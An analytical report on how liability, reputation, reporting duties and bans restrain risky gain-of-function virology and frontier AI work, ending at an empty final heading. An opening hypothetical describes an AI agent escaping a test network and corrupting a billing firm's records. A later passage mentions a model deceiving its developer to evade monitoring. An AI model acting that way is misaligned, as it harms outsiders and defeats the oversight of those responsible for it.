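# Liability, reputation and accountability as restraints on risky research in biotechnology and AI

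## Risky research and the means of restraining it

Research in biology and artificial intelligence can endanger people who have no part in it and may not know it is happening. Courts can make those who cause harm pay damages. Colleagues and customers can turn away from them, public bodies can require them to explain themselves, and governments can forbid the work or refuse to fund it. The same work may also lead to a vaccine or safer software, so a restraint can be too strong as well as too weak.

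Suppose a university laboratory alters an influenza virus so that it spreads through the air between ferrets, to learn which mutations health agencies should watch for. A researcher tears a glove, catches the virus without noticing and takes the train home. Three weeks later, people fall ill in a city she has never visited. The head of the laboratory, the university's safety committee and the agency that paid for the work had all agreed to the experiment without giving the passengers on that train a say.

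Or suppose that an AI company wants to know whether its newest model can find security holes. Engineers run it as an agent, a program that plans and carries out actions on a computer by itself, inside a test network that is meant to be closed, but someone has left one outside connection open. The agent finds it, breaks into the servers of a firm that handles hospital bills and corrupts the records. The company chose the test, the schedule and the number of people who checked the network, but the billing firm and its patients bear the loss.

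An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Economic theory predicts that people who do not bear the risk of their decisions will take more risk than society would want. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applies this prediction to science funding. Grant reviewers weigh a project's promise against its budget, which does not include the risk to the public. If a disaster follows, disaster-response agencies pay much of the bill, although they had no influence over the decision. Farquhar and colleagues call this a hidden subsidy to research institutions.

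Research also has external benefits, since people who never paid for a finding can use it, but these benefits and the risks do not always fall on the same people. At a 2014 symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out that a pandemic threatens everybody, while the benefits of pandemic research go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries.

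The dispute in biology centres on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is uncontroversial, but some could make a pathogen more dangerous. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the virologist Michael Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do this riskier work. In AI, the corresponding actors are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

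The policies on offer for controlling dangerous research suit the small number of actors now doing it. Charo compared them to pollution law for factories, where inspectors can watch a few known pipes. Fertiliser running off thousands of fields needs different rules, and so would dangerous research if it spread to many small laboratories.

### Four kinds of restraint

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, classifies legal controls by when they act, whether they prevent conduct or penalise it, and whether a private person or a public official initiates them. Reputation lies outside his scheme because a laboratory can lose it without any court action, but most of the same questions apply.

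| Restraint | When it acts | Who applies it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability: payment after harm | After harm | The injured party, through a court | Who caused the harm and how large it was; often also whether that party took reasonable care |
| Reputation: loss of standing after exposure | After exposure, with or without harm | Colleagues, funders, journals, customers | That something went wrong, and where |
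| Accountability: duties to explain, certify and accept inspection | Before, during and after the work | A funder, regulator or auditor | What the researchers are doing and what has gone wrong so far |
| Prohibition: no work at all | Before the work | A legislature, regulator, funder or court | Which work is too dangerous to attempt |

All four can also work before any harm occurs, because people anticipate them. A laboratory that expects it would have to pay for an outbreak may buy better equipment before one happens.

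Liability is attractive because officials need to know little in advance. Shavell argues that when the state cannot judge how dangerous an act is, a penalty imposed after harm will fit better than one for the act alone, because the harm is evidence of the danger. His example is a live wire left exposed, where officials do not know how likely anyone is to step on it. By the same argument, penalizing the act is better when the state knows more than the person acting, as with an insecticide that only the state knows to be carcinogenic. Research fits neither case neatly, because a virologist knows her own freezers and staff better than any official does but may know less than an epidemiologist about how the virus would spread in a railway station.

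Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, observes that victims often know better than the state who is harming them, which favours letting them sue, but that people exposed to an invisible carcinogen may not know they have been harmed. A passenger with influenza has no obvious reason to suspect a laboratory, whereas the billing firm can at least check its server logs.

The threat of a lawsuit deters only people with enough assets to lose. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings a gain of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so society is better off without the act. If the law imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, it deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who has at least 50. The gap widens as the harm becomes rarer,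 and catastrophes from research are both rare and very large. If the chance of harm were one in ten thousand and the gain were still 50, the threat of a lawsuit would deter only someone with assets of at least 500,000.

Reputational damage requires only that people hear of something and believe it, without proof of causation or a figure for the harm, so it is quick but indiscriminate. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, told Undark that funders and peer reviewers have changed what they expect without any formal policy. Bad press can make it uncertain whether a trainee's work is publishable two or three years into a project. This testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter and doesn't show how much work stopped.

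Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, already requires the institutions it supports to report significant accidents in work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material within thirty days, and possible exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. NIH (2026) has proposed extending its rules to laboratory research with biohazards in general. Under the AGORA text of the Californian statute, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The agent that corrupted the billing records might not trigger this duty, because the statute covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and property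 damage only above a billion dollars. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without any such harm, but only if it shows an increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Such duties depend on information from the people under scrutiny. Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalising laboratories for promptly reporting accidents and near misses makes everyone less safe in the long run. They suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report. Liability and accountability can therefore interfere with each other.

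Prohibition requires the most foresight. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) starts from the premise that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", and denies it federal funding. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the definition covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous outcomes. Someone must therefore predict the results of experiments that are run because their results are unknown. Charo expected experts to disagree about many proposals, and argued that the burden of proof would decide those cases. If scientists must show that an experiment is needed, all the disputed work stops, and if the government must show that it is unacceptable, all of it proceeds. A funding ban also leaves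 privately funded work lawful, and Jones Day (2026) reports that the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

Economists have mostly argued for combining restraints. According to *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, regulators get rules wrong because they lack information, while liability deters too little because victims may not sue and injurers may not be able to pay. Each partly makes up for the other's failures, so using both is generally better than using either alone. This result comes from a model, and how well it applies to laboratories depends on how badly each restraint fails there.

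### Accident, misuse and product harm

In both opening cases, the harm is accidental and comes directly from the work. Liability suits accidents comparatively well. Farquhar and colleagues note that a laboratory-made pandemic requires a series of steps, and that past accidents and models of disease spread give some basis, though a thin one, for estimating each. Insurers and courts can use these estimates. Tracing an escape to its source still may not show who was at fault. After poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, prosecutors could not show that any specific party had been negligent.

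Misuse occurs when someone else deliberately uses research results to cause harm. A reader of the influenza paper might build the virus, or a thief might copy the AI model and use it to attack a bank. A court would then have to decide how much responsibility the researcher bears for the criminal's act. Farquhar and colleagues expect such cases to be long, and fear that vague liability for misuse would deter scientists from harmless work. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed gain-of-function research for the US government, judged the risks from malicious acts to be at least as large as those from accidents, though it did not quantify the risk from the published findings themselves. On that estimate, a restraint that covers only accidents leaves at least half of the combined risk unaddressed.

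Prohibiting risky research prevents misuse of its results, provided that nobody does the work elsewhere. Accountability can also help prevent misuse through security duties and review before publication, but the record of review is weak. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals in which none reported having refused a paper on security grounds.

Product harm comes later, when a finished drug or a released chatbot injures someone. Liability and reputation are stronger restraints here than in research, because the victim can usually name the maker, the maker has sales revenue to pay with, and dissatisfied customers can leave. A successful lawsuit over a product is therefore weak evidence that liability would restrain a laboratory whose potential victims are strangers to it. The Californian statute draws a similar boundary. A developer must publish a report on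 a new model when deploying it, but under the definition in the AGORA text, giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. For AI the categories can overlap, since a customer who uses a released model to attack a bank is misusing a finished product.

### Moderating, halting or idle

Each restraint is judged here by its effect on research. A restraint moderates research if researchers take more care or drop the riskiest projects while most useful output continues. It halts research if output collapses. It is idle if neither care nor output changes.

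These outcomes do not correspond one-to-one with the four restraints. A narrow prohibition could moderate a field, if it ended a handful of experiments while the rest of virology carried on, and liability could halt a field altogether. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that when courts make errors, firms cannot predict what they will owe, so some never enter the business or never innovate, even where society would have gained more from their work than they would. They propose setting safety standards in advance and reducing or removing liability for firms that comply.

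Researchers could test whether a restraint has made biology laboratories more careful by comparing the number of exposures and escapes per year of laboratory work before and after it began, and with the same figure for laboratories it does not cover. Raw counts can mislead, because a new reporting duty may double the number of reports while accidents fall. NIH incident reports, available to the public under the Freedom of Information Act, are one possible source, but calculating a rate from them also requires a measure of work done. Spending on containment and training would be a useful check. For AI, the equivalent measures are how often an agent acts outside its test environment per thousand runs and what share of tests takes place on networks with no outside connection. AI companies hold most of these figures internally.

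Research output is easy to measure by counting grants, papers and model releases, but the count has to separate risky work from other work. Undark reports that after the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014, a number of influenza projects were put on hold that officials later judged to be low-risk. That is a sign that the pause halted research, though a delay of a few months is not a collapse. Applications and the number of new trainees matter too, since a list of grants doesn't show projects that nobody proposed. A fall in output at home may also mean only that the work and its risk have moved to a private funder or another country.

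The value of lost research is harder to establish. Gryphon Scientific quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. Critics of the 2005 work that reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus complained that it promised vague future benefits, but the researchers later argued that it had helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. If a ban had stopped that work, a study conducted in 2007 would have found almost no lost benefit.

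A restraint that has no effect can easily look successful, because serious accidents are rare. A laboratory with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape each year has a 97 per cent chance of going thirty years without one, whether or not anything restrains it. Evidence that a restraint works therefore has to come largely from near misses and precautions, which are common enough to count.

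## How liability changes the incentive to take care

The prospect of paying damages encourages a laboratory to take precautions, and the strength of that incentive depends on what an injured person must prove to collect. In most accident cases, the claimant must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care.

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. In the influenza case, a passenger who fell ill would have to show that the laboratory owed a duty of care to people it had never met. He would also have to show that someone there breached that duty, perhaps by continuing to work with a torn glove, that the laboratory's virus rather than a natural one infected him, and that he lost health or wages as a result. The billing firm in the AI case could easily document its damage. Its dispute with the AI company would probably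 be about breach, especially whether reasonable engineers would have found the open connection.

American courts usually decide whether a precaution was reasonable by weighing its cost against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the resulting loss. Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that P means the reduction in probability that the precaution brings. He imagines a blasting company that can prevent $5,000 of expected harm with a $1,000 safety barrier. A second $1,000 barrier would prevent only $500 more, so the company is not negligent if it stops at one, although some danger remains.

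Courts apply this test to a narrow set of choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would examine the laboratory's gloves and training records but probably not the decision to make the virus transmissible. Weil expects that an AI developer that did the customary testing before release would usually escape liability if someone bypassed the model's safeguards to run an internet scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

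### Care level and activity level

The SUV example separates two decisions. The care level is how carefully someone carries out an activity, and the activity level is how much of it they do. Economists model care first. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell supposes that an injurer spends x on care and that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss L, the total expected cost to society is

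x + p(x)L.

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At x*, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm he causes whether or not he took reasonable care. His expected cost is therefore x + p(x)L, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so he chooses x*. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court sets the required level of care at x*. An injurer who spends x* is not liable, so he has no reason to spend more. If he spends less, he is liable and his expected cost is x + p(x)L. That is at least x* + p(x*)L, which is more than the x* he would pay by meeting the standard.

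Strict liability and negligence have different effects once the injurer can also choose how often to act. Let z be the number of times he acts and b(z) his benefit. The social goal is to maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)L), and a strictly liable injurer has the same goal. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays no damages and so maximises b(z) − zx*. He carries on until one more repetition is worth only x* to him, although it costs society x* + p(x*)L. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which first set out this result, illustrates it with taxis. Careful taxi drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit will charge fares that leave out those injuries, so passengers take too many rides. A careful AI company that sells the use of its agents will likewise set prices that leave out the damage they do to strangers' computers. Shavell adds that a court could partly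 correct this by demanding more care than x*, which makes each repetition more expensive.

A negligence rule produces the right level of care only if courts can observe care and judge what it is worth. A court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often he checked his mirrors. In a laboratory, it can check the airlock's service history more easily than whether a tired technician was paying attention, or whether researchers could have answered the same question with a weakened strain. Strict liability gives the laboratory a reason to attend to all of these, because the laboratory pays for an escape regardless of what the court can observe. Under negligence, an injurer who fears that a court will wrongly find him careless may also take too much care.

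Strict liability gives victims who expect full compensation less financial reason to protect themselves. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims, but they cannot examine everything a victim does, and they rarely consider how much he exposed himself to the danger. Shavell proved in his 1980 article that no liability rule based on care and harm can correct the activity levels of both sides, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. In his later article, he argues that injurers' behaviour usually matters more, partly because people have good reasons to avoid injury whether or not anyone will compensate them, but he makes an exception for harm that is mainly to property. Of the two opening cases, only the billing firm's falls under that exception. The firm can install security updates and keep backups, and might do less of both if the AI company always paid, whereas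 the train passenger can do almost nothing about a virus he has never heard of.

Shavell finds that negligence also gives better incentives than strict liability where several injurers act independently. For example, one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third run it as an agent. If strict liability divides the damages among them, each will compare the cost of its precautions with only part of the loss. Under negligence, a company pays for the whole loss if it is the only careless one.

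### An illustrative laboratory

In this hypothetical example, an escape from a laboratory would cause $10bn of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. A precaution costing $1m a year would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $1m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $10m | $2m |
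| Total cost to society | $10m | $3m |
| Laboratory's cost under strict liability | $10m | $3m |
| Laboratory's cost under negligence | $10m | $1m |

The precaution saves $8m in expected harm, so the laboratory is negligent under the Hand formula if it goes without it, and will buy it under either rule. A further $1m precaution that cut the chance from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6,000 would save only about $0.3m, so the laboratory would not buy it under either rule.

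Now suppose the laboratory would carry out the work for a single project, which is worth $2.5m a year to it before these costs. Under negligence it pays $1m, gains $1.5m and goes ahead. Under strict liability it faces $3m in costs, so it drops the project. If nobody else benefits from the research, dropping it is right, because society would lose $0.5m a year if it continued.

Suppose instead that outsiders benefit too, and that the project is worth $5m a year to society as a whole, including the laboratory's own $2.5m. Society would now gain a net $2m from the project, but strict liability still deters the laboratory, because it pays for all of the harm and receives only half of the benefit. Under a negligence rule, the laboratory disregards both the harm and the benefit to outsiders, so it goes ahead, which is the better result in this case.

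Defenders of strict liability can reply that grants already pay for the outside benefits. If a funder pays the laboratory $2.5m for what others will gain, the project is worth $5m to the laboratory and goes ahead even under strict liability. Any payment above $0.5m would be enough. Also excusing the laboratory from liability for the remaining $2m of expected harm would subsidise it twice, and the second subsidy would be largest for the most dangerous projects, whatever their value. This is a convincing argument for supporting research through grants rather than relief from liability, but it assumes that grants reflect the value of findings to outsiders. A grant that covers only salaries and equipment may already be included in the $2.5m that the project is worth to the laboratory without the extra payment. In that case, a change to strict liability would also require larger grants for the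 projects worth keeping, and funders would have to decide whether each was worth the extra money.

AI companies rely more on customers than on grants. Weil argues that strict liability would slow them down only when the expected damages begin to rival the benefits of a new system, which is when society should want them to slow down. This argument holds for benefits that customers pay for, but not for published safety research, which competitors can use for free. Weil accepts that companies would do too little of this research even if they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, and he suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

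### From Rylands v Fletcher to abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous undertakings goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's coal mines nearby. The House of Lords held Rylands liable although he was not at fault. The rule that grew out of the case applies to someone who makes a "non-natural" use of his land by bringing onto it something that is dangerous if it escapes. According to Shavell, English courts take "non-natural" to mean mainly that the use creates an unusually high risk. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the result in 1881, pointing out that there is a limit to how closely a trial can examine precautions. He therefore thought it safest to put the loss on the person who chooses them.

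The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the current one, strict liability applies to an activity that creates a foreseeable and "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not "one of common usage". Lawyers call such an activity abnormally dangerous, and blasting is the standard example. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil explains that a judge decides whether an activity meets this test, while a jury normally decides whether a defendant breached a duty of care.

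Harm from research that aims to make a virus more transmissible should count as foreseeable, since a virologist who tries to make influenza spread between ferrets could hardly claim not to have foreseen that it might spread between people. For AI, Weil points to a public statement on the risk of extinction that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Their companies would find it awkward to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. But a general warning about extinction is weaker evidence that they should have foreseen damage to a hospital's bills.

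A judge would find it harder to decide whether the risk is "highly significant". Blasting does harm fairly often, while an escape from a good laboratory is very unlikely but could do enormous harm. In the invented example, $2m of expected harm remains each year after the laboratory has taken every precaution worth its cost. A judge who looked at that figure could reasonably call the risk significant, but one who looked only at the 1-in-5,000 chance might not. For frontier AI training, there isn't even a rough agreed estimate of the risk. Training is also mostly computation inside a data centre, and much of the danger comes later, when a company lets the model act on other computers during tests or after release. Weil treats training and deployment together as the dangerous activity, but a judge could separate them.

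The harm must also be physical. Deaths from influenza or an attack on a power grid would qualify. Corrupted billing records or an emptied bank account may not, in which case strict liability would not cover some of the most plausible damage from AI agents.

The test requires that the danger remain despite reasonable care. A laboratory would argue that proper containment makes its work safe, and a claimant would answer that gloves tear and people fail to notice. Shavell thinks the danger should be judged against the care that courts accept in practice, not perfect care. That helps the claimant, because courts cannot detect many of the lapses that happen in laboratories. It is easier to argue that AI meets this requirement. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Misuse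 is a difficulty in both fields, however, because the test assumes that everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a thief who uses a stolen model to attack a bank does not.

Whether the riskiest virology or the training of frontier AI models counts as common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Few laboratories make influenza more transmissible and few companies train frontier models, but a court could describe the virology more broadly as "microbiological research", which is common. The Restatement also allows a court to treat a single company's business as common if it is pervasive in the community, as with a gas supplier whose pipes run under every street. An AI company could argue that its models are now as pervasive. The better answer is that the public uses the models but does not train them, so this element should protect ordinary use of AI more than training. Courts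 have been generous to defendants on this element, though, and some have classed the storage of petroleum products and the transport of hazardous substances as common.

Shavell would abolish the American requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Strict liability gives a company the same incentive to take care however many other companies do the same thing. He found no such requirement in any other country he examined. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), an English court held that a tannery was not liable for polluting a water supply because it could not have foreseen the damage, but added that the chemical's common use in tanning would not have been an excuse. Under the American requirement, if cheaper equipment allowed thousands of laboratories to alter viruses, the total danger would grow while the legal case for strict liability weakened.

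### When liability is preferable to regulation

Even strict liability may be a poor substitute for rules made in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that society broadly follows these criteria, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

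The argument that liability leaves decisions to those who know most about the risk is stronger in AI than in biology. In the interview with Filan, Weil argues that most of the expertise is inside the companies and that governments will struggle to match it. A company that feared liability might wait six months for better tools to inspect its model, while no official would know enough to order the delay. But Weil also says that the leading companies do not yet know how to build safe systems, and liability affects precautions only through the injurer's own estimate of the risk. If the laboratory in the example thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, the $1m precaution would appear to save only $0.8m, and the laboratory would not buy it even under strict liability. Developers and laboratories in both fields can underestimate risk in this way. In virology, a public agency that collects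 accident reports from many laboratories may know the true frequency of escapes better than any one of them.

Most universities could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, and an AI company could not pay for a large enough disaster. This weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. If a precaution costs $1m, a laboratory with $1.1bn to lose would not take it under strict liability, because it would reduce the damages the laboratory expects to pay by only $0.88m. Under negligence, the laboratory would take the precaution, because doing so would remove its entire expected liability of $1.1m.

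Liability has a serious weakness in pathogen research, because a laboratory that causes an outbreak may escape a lawsuit if the outbreak could have had a natural source. Suppose a strain causes two natural outbreaks for every one that starts in a particular laboratory, and courts cannot tell them apart. If courts require proof that the laboratory was more likely than not the source, it will never have to pay. Shavell shows that courts could restore the incentive to take care by making the laboratory pay a third of the loss from every outbreak, since its expected payments would then equal the harm it caused. But courts would need to know how often the laboratory's work causes outbreaks, which is usually the point in dispute. Break-ins by AI agents are easier to trace, but other AI harms, such as Weil's example of election interference, have no obvious claimant. Weil also doubts that anyone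 could sue a developer for releasing a model that pushed its competitors to rush and take less care.

Liability can be cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. This matters most for activities with many participants and few accidents. Few laboratories and companies do the most dangerous work, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the harm at stake. A single trial over the origin of an outbreak, with thousands of claimants and rival experts, could cost more than years of inspection. Released AI systems, however, may cause many small injuries in places that no inspector could watch, and for those it is cheaper to let the victims sue.

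## Compulsory insurance and charges for harms too large to pay

A person or organisation that cannot pay the damages it may cause is judgment-proof. In the illustrative laboratory, an escape would cause $10bn of harm, and a $1m precaution would cut the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Suppose the university that owns the laboratory has $500m in assets. It can lose only that $500m, whatever a court awards, so under strict liability it expects to pay $0.5m a year without the precaution and $0.1m with it. The precaution would save the university $0.4m but cost $1m, so the university does not buy it, and the expected harm to outsiders is $8m a year higher than it would be with the precaution.

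A negligence rule would work no better here, because even removing the university's whole expected liability would save it only $0.5m. A more dangerous virus would not change its decision either, because it would still have only $500m to lose if an escape caused $100bn of harm.

An insurer with enough capital can restore the incentive. If the university holds cover for the full $10bn, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out, the premium is $10m a year without the precaution and $2m with it. The university buys the precaution to save $8m in premiums, provided the insurer can check that it is in place. But no university in this position would choose to buy such a policy, because most of the premium would go towards damages it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. The law would have to require the cover before the work could begin, much as Texas requires bonds from oil well operators.

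### Putting the risk into the grant

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie applied this reasoning to gain-of-function research in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016), and published a fuller version the following year. They want every proposal that could lead to a catastrophe to include an independent estimate of the expected damage in its cost. Reviewers would then weigh scientific promise against the total cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. Nobody would have to put a dollar value on the benefits, which Gryphon Scientific had been unable to do. A team that found a safer way to answer the same question would have a cheaper proposal. Governments would raise research budgets to match, so that money moved from riskier to safer projects without shrinking the life sciences.

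An insurer could make the estimate. A legislature would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents in this research and require grant-holders to buy insurance. It would also define which losses count, perhaps including illness but excluding a resort's cancelled bookings. Farquhar and colleagues like this approach because insurers lose money if they set the price too low and lose customers if they set it too high, which leaves less room for political pressure. They also expect insurers to allow for the winner's curse, the tendency of the bidder who most underestimates a risk to win the business. Discounts for safer equipment would reward people for inventing it. Many universities currently self-insure, which means they plan to pay claims from their own funds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that some university financial planners never consider what particular laboratories are doing.

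Insurers may be unwilling to sell this cover, and in 2017 there was no functioning market for it. A bad pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. With so few laboratories to insure, building a model of the risk could also cost more than the premiums would bring in. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise the models and cap liability at a stated figure for the industry.

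A cap weakens the incentive to take precautions but may still leave enough of it. With a $2bn cap, the laboratory in the example would still save $1.6m a year in premiums by buying its $1m precaution. The precaution and the remaining premium would together cost it $1.4m a year, while the full cost to society is $3m. A project worth $2.5m to the laboratory would therefore go ahead even if nobody else benefited from it. In this example, the laboratory takes the right level of care under the cap but does too much risky research, as it would under a negligence rule.

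Insurance also creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A large excess, the part of each loss that the policyholder must pay, would reduce this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a scientist who harmed the public in an accident would suffer enough in other ways to deter recklessness. That is plausible for recklessness, but the prospect of such suffering does little to prevent an accident caused by a torn glove that nobody notices, or to persuade a finance office to replace an old airlock.

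Alternatively, the state could set a charge itself. A public body would estimate the risk of each kind of work and convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. The laboratory would pay the charge to a central authority, perhaps the agencies that would have to deal with a disaster. This needs no willing insurer, and it works for misuse, where a court might never establish whose paper a terrorist had read. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that insurance could reach such cases through market-share liability, under which each possible source pays in proportion to its share of the activity. But one virology paper can be far more useful to a terrorist than another, so a laboratory's share of the research may be a poor guide to its share of the danger.

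A public assessor would have no profit at stake, so scientists and politicians could push it toward a convenient figure. It might also lack the expertise to estimate the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that Gryphon Scientific did not fully endorse its own estimates of absolute risk. They also leave open who should receive the money when the people at risk live all over the world.

Two of the suggestions for making the state's charge workable create a further problem. Farquhar and colleagues would set one charge for each category of work to save paperwork, and would leave recent accidents out of the calculation to protect honest reporting. A laboratory would then pay the same whether or not it bought the $1m precaution, so it would have no financial reason to buy it. The charge would reduce the amount of dangerous work but would not make the remaining work safer unless officials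 also inspected laboratories and gave discounts for precautions they had verified.

Either scheme could push research abroad if only some countries adopted it. Farquhar and colleagues expect many researchers to stay because they want to work in the top laboratories. They also propose that leading journals require proof of insurance before accepting certain papers. This requirement would also cover privately funded scientists, but not companies that don't want to publish.

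The 2016 paper does not choose between compulsory insurance and a charge. Insurance has an advantage for accidents because insurers can adjust the premium to what a particular laboratory does. The charge is more promising for misuse of published findings, despite its weaknesses.

### A price that depends on disputed odds

Setting an insurance premium or a charge requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and virologists' and epidemiologists' estimates have differed by a factor of millions. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) multiplies the rate of infections recorded in American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. This gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory working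 on a transmissible new influenza virus would cause a pandemic in any year. The paper puts the possible death toll at between 2 million and 1.4 billion.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that the record came from other pathogens and laboratories. Accounting for his own laboratory's containment and its precautions for staff, he calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

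The table converts these odds into a yearly price for one laboratory. It values each death at $1m, a round, illustrative figure well below what American agencies use for deaths in the United States. It also applies the same death tolls to Fouchier's odds. The last column shows the price if the law capped liability at $10bn.

| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Price if 2 million die | Price if 1.4 billion die | Price with a $10bn cap |
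|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Lipsitch and Inglesby, high) | $2bn | $1.4tn | $10m |
| 1 in 10,000 (Lipsitch and Inglesby, low) | $200m | $140bn | $1m |
| 1 in 33 billion (Fouchier) | $60 | $42,000 | $0.30 |

Without a cap, a charge based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's odds would end the research, since no ordinary grant could cover even $200m a year, while one based on Fouchier's odds would barely affect it. The scheme is meant to turn the argument over banning the work into an ordinary budget decision, but the choice of odds largely determines that decision. A cap removes the need to agree on the death toll, but not on the odds.

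Neither estimate is a safe basis for a price. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied an average from many laboratories to a few specialised ones. Fouchier's figure is harder to accept, because 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. The chance that he overlooked some way for his precautions to fail together must be far greater than 1 in 33 billion, and that alone should raise the price. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even a very uncertain figure is better than an unstated one, because people can dispute it openly. Insurance also tests the figure, since an insurer has to risk its own money on it. An insurer would be unlikely to accept the 30 cents a year that Fouchier's figure implies for covering a $10bn loss.

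### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power faced the same difficulties in the 1950s, when insurers thought a reactor accident could be too large to cover and too hard to model. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the Act made operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much private insurance as the market would sell. It also channels claims to the operator, whose insurance pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue.

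The operator's own insurance policy pays first. If that runs out, every operator in the country must contribute to a common pool, which stood at more than $10bn in 2017. If the pool also runs out, the industry owes nothing more, and victims would depend on Congress for further help.

Critics call this cap a subsidy, because operators get a free guarantee against the worst accidents and may therefore take too much risk. Farquhar and colleagues add that operators need not set their pool contributions aside in advance, and a serious accident might damage the whole industry's finances just when the payments fell due. They suggest catastrophe bonds instead, in which investors put up the money beforehand, earn interest on it and lose it if the disaster happens.

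The subsidy argument is weaker for companies that could never have paid, since bankruptcy already limits what they pay. A statutory cap lowers that limit only if it is below the company's assets. A $10bn cap with compulsory cover would make a university with $500m liable for twenty times as much as it could otherwise pay, while the same cap would excuse an AI company with $100bn in the bank from damages it could afford. The pool is harder to copy in biology than the cap, because a dozen universities with $500m each could raise only $6bn between them, even by giving up everything they own, and the illustrative escape costs $10bn.

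### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

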